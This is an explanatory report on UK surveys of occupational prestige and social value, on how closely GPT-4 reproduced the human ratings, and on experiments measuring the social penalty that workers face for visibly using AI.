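
Making hidden AI workers visible would earn them recognition only if other people thought well of the work. In March 2022, Newlands and Lutz asked people in the UK about hundreds of jobs, including one of these hidden ones, chatbot conversation trainer. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) reports that it averaged 33 for prestige and 29 for social value on scales from 0 to 100.

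### Prestige and social value

Occupational prestige is how much standing people think an occupation has, and occupational social value is how much they think it contributes to society. The two often go together. Cardiologists, for example, averaged about 82 on both.

But a job can have much more prestige than social value, or the reverse. An investment banker's job has prestige because it is well paid and hard to get, but many people would struggle to say who benefits from it. In DL News' *Brits rank crypto traders near escorts in usefulness to society*, Lutz says that respondents tended to see financial occupations as more prestigious than socially valuable. Lifeguards scored higher for social value (69) than for prestige (57). They save lives, but the job needs no degree and is often seasonal.

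Sociologists have studied prestige for decades, often without asking about it directly. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, the 1977 international scale that many researchers still use combines measures of several related concepts, and the main American survey asks about "social standing". Interest in social value is more recent. It grew after David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that some jobs contribute nothing, and again during the pandemic, when people came to value essential workers whose occupations had little prestige.

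### How the surveys worked

Newlands and Lutz listed 576 occupation titles, with at least one for each of the 436 groups in the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations. They added four roles that are not occupations, such as student and retiree. To check that the British public understood the titles, they had 50 people describe what someone with each title does at work, and replaced any title that ten or more did not understand.

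They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that supplies people for surveys, and matched them to the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. One group of 1,219 people rated prestige and a separate group of 1,210 rated social value, so nobody's answers to one question could affect their answers to the other. Each participant used a slider to rate about 245 job titles, which included the same 134 core titles for everyone and about a quarter of the rest. The researchers left "prestige" and "social value" undefined to avoid steering the answers.

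The median participant finished in 19 minutes, or less than five seconds per title, so the scores reflect first impressions. That suits a study of an occupation's public image, but people might answer differently after learning what the job involves. The study also left its terms undefined, so some participants may have taken "social value" to mean usefulness and others morality.

Newlands and Lutz published the scores in *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* (2024), with a list of 130 occupations for researchers who cannot ask about all 576. Prestige and social value were correlated but distinct. Occupations with highly educated workers ranked highest, and stigmatised or illegal occupations ranked lowest.

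### The low social value of digital jobs

Newlands and Lutz (2024), in *Mapping the prestige and social value of occupations in the digital economy*, looked more closely at 76 digital occupations. People rated these as modest in prestige and lower in social value than comparable jobs outside the digital economy. The comparison matters because many digital jobs are in sales or entertainment and might have scored low for that reason alone.

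The average social value score across the whole list was 49. DL News gives these scores for some of the digital occupations:

- Fitness influencer: 28.2
- Cryptocurrency trader: 27.9
- Fashion influencer: 26.6
- Cryptocurrency miner: 26.6
- Travel influencer: 22.4
- Online pornographic content creator: 17.1

The article's headline compares crypto traders with escorts, who scored 27.7. Only about 300 people rated each title outside the core list, and their ratings of crypto traders varied unusually widely, so that score has a margin of error of about three points. The order of traders, escorts and miners therefore means very little. The gap between all three and general practitioners, who scored 83.6, is far too large to be due to chance.

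The low crypto scores surprised Lutz, who thought negative press coverage might explain them. Confusion may also have contributed, since he said many people mistook crypto miners for crypto traders. "Cryptocurrency miner" still stayed on the list, which suggests that some fairly vague answers passed the comprehension test.

The survey took place in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone rating the job of chatbot trainer then may have pictured a person writing scripts for a bank's customer-service bot. People who now use chatbots every day might rate it quite differently.

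### Who rates which jobs more highly

Newlands and Lutz report that younger people and ethnic minorities saw digital occupations more favourably. Gmyrek and colleagues report that ethnic minority status predicted ratings better than age or gender in an earlier analysis of prestige and social value.

They also compared the two groups whose views on prestige differed most, white women and non-white men, both aged 55 or over. The women rated mainly professional and managerial jobs higher than the men did, while the men gave higher scores to machine operators, service and sales workers, technicians and people in elementary occupations such as cleaning. Only 20% of these men were born in the UK. The authors suggest that migration explains the difference, because newcomers often take lower-ranked jobs and find the professions closed to them.

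The explanation is plausible, and it fits what migrant riders told Newlands about getting into the Scandinavian labour market. But one part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The authors took the 20 occupations that women ranked highest and the 20 they ranked lowest, and found that men's scores were almost always less extreme. Some of this would happen by chance, because occupations chosen for their extreme scores in one group tend to score closer to the average in any other.

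### GPT-4 as a survey respondent

Paweł Gmyrek, a researcher at the International Labour Organization, joined Newlands and Lutz to test whether a language model could reproduce the survey. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The *British Journal of Industrial Relations* published a version of the study as Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2025).

The researchers used a script to send GPT-4 each of the 580 titles separately. They instructed the model to answer as an average UK resident, taking the country's social and demographic diversity into account, and to give a single score from 0 to 100. They ran the whole list 50 times and, in the first round, also asked for a written justification of each score. The table compares the average scores from people and from GPT-4.

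| Occupation | Prestige, people | Prestige, GPT-4 | Social value, people | Social value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 82.0 | 87.8 | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| General practitioner | 78.1 | 85.0 | 83.6 | 91.5 |
| Lifeguard | 57.3 | 45.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Charity collector | 31.8 | 57.8 | 44.5 | 78.2 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | 33.2 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 60.5 |
| Online scammer | 5.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
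| Average of all 580 titles | 45.9 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 63.5 |

GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did overall, especially for social value. To see whether it ranked occupations as people did, the authors standardised the scores, measuring how far each occupation lay above or below the average for its own set. The standardised scores correlated at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was weakest for clerical jobs, at 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value.

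Standardising the scores matters because GPT-4's average was higher than people's. For example, both gave lifeguards a social value of about 70, but that was 20 points above the average human score and only 6 points above GPT-4's. Relative to other jobs, GPT-4 therefore rated lifeguards lower than people did.

A high overall correlation can also hide large errors about particular jobs. Of the 580 job titles, GPT-4 was off by more than half a standard deviation for 110 on prestige and 132 on social value. Five of the seven occupations it overrated most on social value were digital: email marketer, chatbot conversation trainer, data miner, online video content creator and chatbot operator. Lutz (2024), in *Digital avatars for different professions*, reports that GPT-4 gave email marketers and video creators about 60, compared with about 28 from people.

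GPT-4 was asked to predict public opinion, so these errors do not show that it was wrong about how much the jobs contribute. Someone who knows what chatbot trainers do might well prefer GPT-4's score to the public's.

By contrast, GPT-4 underrated illegal and stigmatised occupations. It gave almost all the illegal ones zero for prestige every time, while people gave even a pimp nearly 8. Its justifications included strong moral condemnation of the scammer and the human trafficker. The model seems to have treated prestige as approval, but an organised crime boss, one of the occupations it underrated most, can have standing among people who disapprove of him.

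The authors used GPT-4's justifications as a guide to its reasoning, and concluded from them that it may overvalue formal qualifications and undervalue the social role of a job like lifeguarding. They should have been more cautious, because the prompt told GPT-4 to write the score before the justification, so the justification could not have been the reasoning that produced the score. For example, GPT-4 had already given the charity collector's job 85 for social value when it wrote that some people feel pressured by street collectors.

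### Whose opinions GPT-4 reproduced

GPT-4's prestige scores best fitted the views of white men and women over 25, and worst fitted those of non-white men of all ages and non-white women aged 55 or over. When the researchers told the model to answer as a non-white man of 55 or over, it explained only one percentage point more of the variation in that group's scores. Small groups have noisier averages, which would worsen the fit for any method, but GPT-4's justifications also contained no credible reason why this group might judge jobs differently.

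Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned the order of occupations from published prestige scales. That cannot fully explain its performance, because it did almost as well on social value, which researchers had only begun to study.

The authors recommend using language models to pilot surveys but advise against replacing human respondents with them, particularly in research on minorities. They also warn that a model's judgements could influence the public's. For example, a teenager who asks a chatbot about becoming a video creator might get a more favourable view of the job than people nearby would give. They did not test whether such answers change anyone's opinion.

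The researchers generated the main GPT-4 scores in June 2023 and repeated the prestige ratings that November, with nearly identical results, but we can infer little from this about the models that have since replaced GPT-4. *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models* builds four prestige scales from language models and checks them against human ones. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) cites research by Lyu and Thompson in which language models judging occupational questions kept items in the right order but differed from people on absolute amounts. That matches the GPT-4 result, although the questions were different. A proper repeat would need a new survey as well as a new model, because public opinion of digital jobs may also have changed.

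### The Zurich programme on human-AI hybridity

In Zurich, Newlands has moved from studying the standing of whole occupations to studying what happens when individual workers combine their efforts with AI, which her team calls human-AI hybridity. The University of Zurich lists augmentation, transparency and "temporal trade-offs" among the team's themes. Temporal trade-offs could include whether the time a worker saves by having AI draft a report is lost in checking it. The university's announcements describe the programme's aims but do not report findings.

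The idea builds on a 2022 article about "hybrid intelligence" that Newlands wrote with Lutz and Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi. The article covered both how people can improve an AI system, as data workers do when they correct its outputs, and how AI can extend what people can do, as when a radiologist consults it about a scan.

Newlands titled her inaugural lecture, scheduled for 7 December 2026, "The Social Penalties of Human Augmentation". According to the announcement, *Inaugural Lecture by Prof. Dr. Gemma Newlands on Monday, December 7* (2026), the University of Zurich will livestream the lecture and post a recording about five working days later. The announcement does not summarize her argument.

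### Do people think less of workers who use AI?

Other researchers have already measured social penalties for using AI at work. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and others did judge AI users that way.

The three researchers, all at Duke University, had presented some of the results the year before in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024). Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users.

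The penalty for using AI depended on the job and on who was judging. An experiment described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* compared candidates who regularly used AI with candidates who used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. AI users seemed a worse fit for manual tasks, but the penalty disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI, and they were even rated slightly higher. People who often used AI were less likely to consider other AI users lazy.

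This makes it harder to interpret the penalty as plain prejudice, because an employer hiring for a manual task may reasonably wonder why a candidate's use of AI is relevant. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) report a better test in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*. They showed reviewers the same computer code and varied only the account of how an engineer had produced it. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

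According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticised using AI for coding or scheduling far less than using it for social tasks, where it suggested that the person did not care.

### An experiment with 450 remote workers

If workers expect a penalty, they may use AI less even when it would help them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this with a field experiment on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In July 2025 he hired 450 workers in the United States to categorise 50 blurred images each. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", and then saw an AI recommendation. If it differed from their answer, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. He told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

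The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to do it again for twice as much. An HR specialist's scores would influence who got an offer. Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see. For the control group, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the other workers, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

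Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their use of AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Visibility also made them spend about two seconds longer on their first choice, but those choices became no more accurate. Accepting every recommendation would have given about 85% accuracy, so workers relied on the AI too little even when their use was private, and even less when it was visible.

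Almog explains the result with a simple model. Let *p* be the worker's confidence that her own answer is right and *κ* the probability that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects a penalty for relying on AI, equivalent to a loss of *λ* in accuracy, she switches only when *p* is below *κ − λ*. If *κ* is 85% and *λ* is 10 percentage points, a worker who is 80% sure would switch in private but keep her own answer in public, even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

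The workers themselves penalized switching to the AI's answer. Almog had some of the workers he rehired score other workers' profiles, and based part of their pay on their eventual partner's accuracy. They lowered a profile's score slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer. In the model, that makes *λ* a little over a third, so a worker facing these judges should follow the AI only when she is less than about 50% sure of her own answer.

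Almog also investigated what workers feared their use of AI would reveal. He let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average. Reassuring the HR specialist about the workers' good records, and telling the workers so, did not bring their use of AI back up.

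The experiment is strong evidence that visibility itself changes behaviour, because the workers did a real job and random assignment kept everything else the same. But it covers only one short task with an unusually clear measure of success. Almog argues that the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where employers judge people on vaguer criteria. It could be smaller where managers expect staff to use AI and would rate them lower for refusing.

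Colleagues' reactions may matter as much as employers'. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* finds that people think worse of colleagues who work with AI and help them less. But *Inspired or entitled?* argues that using AI reveals less about a person once everyone does it. It also argues that colleagues respond to the results too, and that their response depends on how closely their tasks are connected.

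Until then, workers have a reason not to mention that they use AI. Employees may hide it altogether, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Newlands had found that AI vendors do the opposite and hide the human work.
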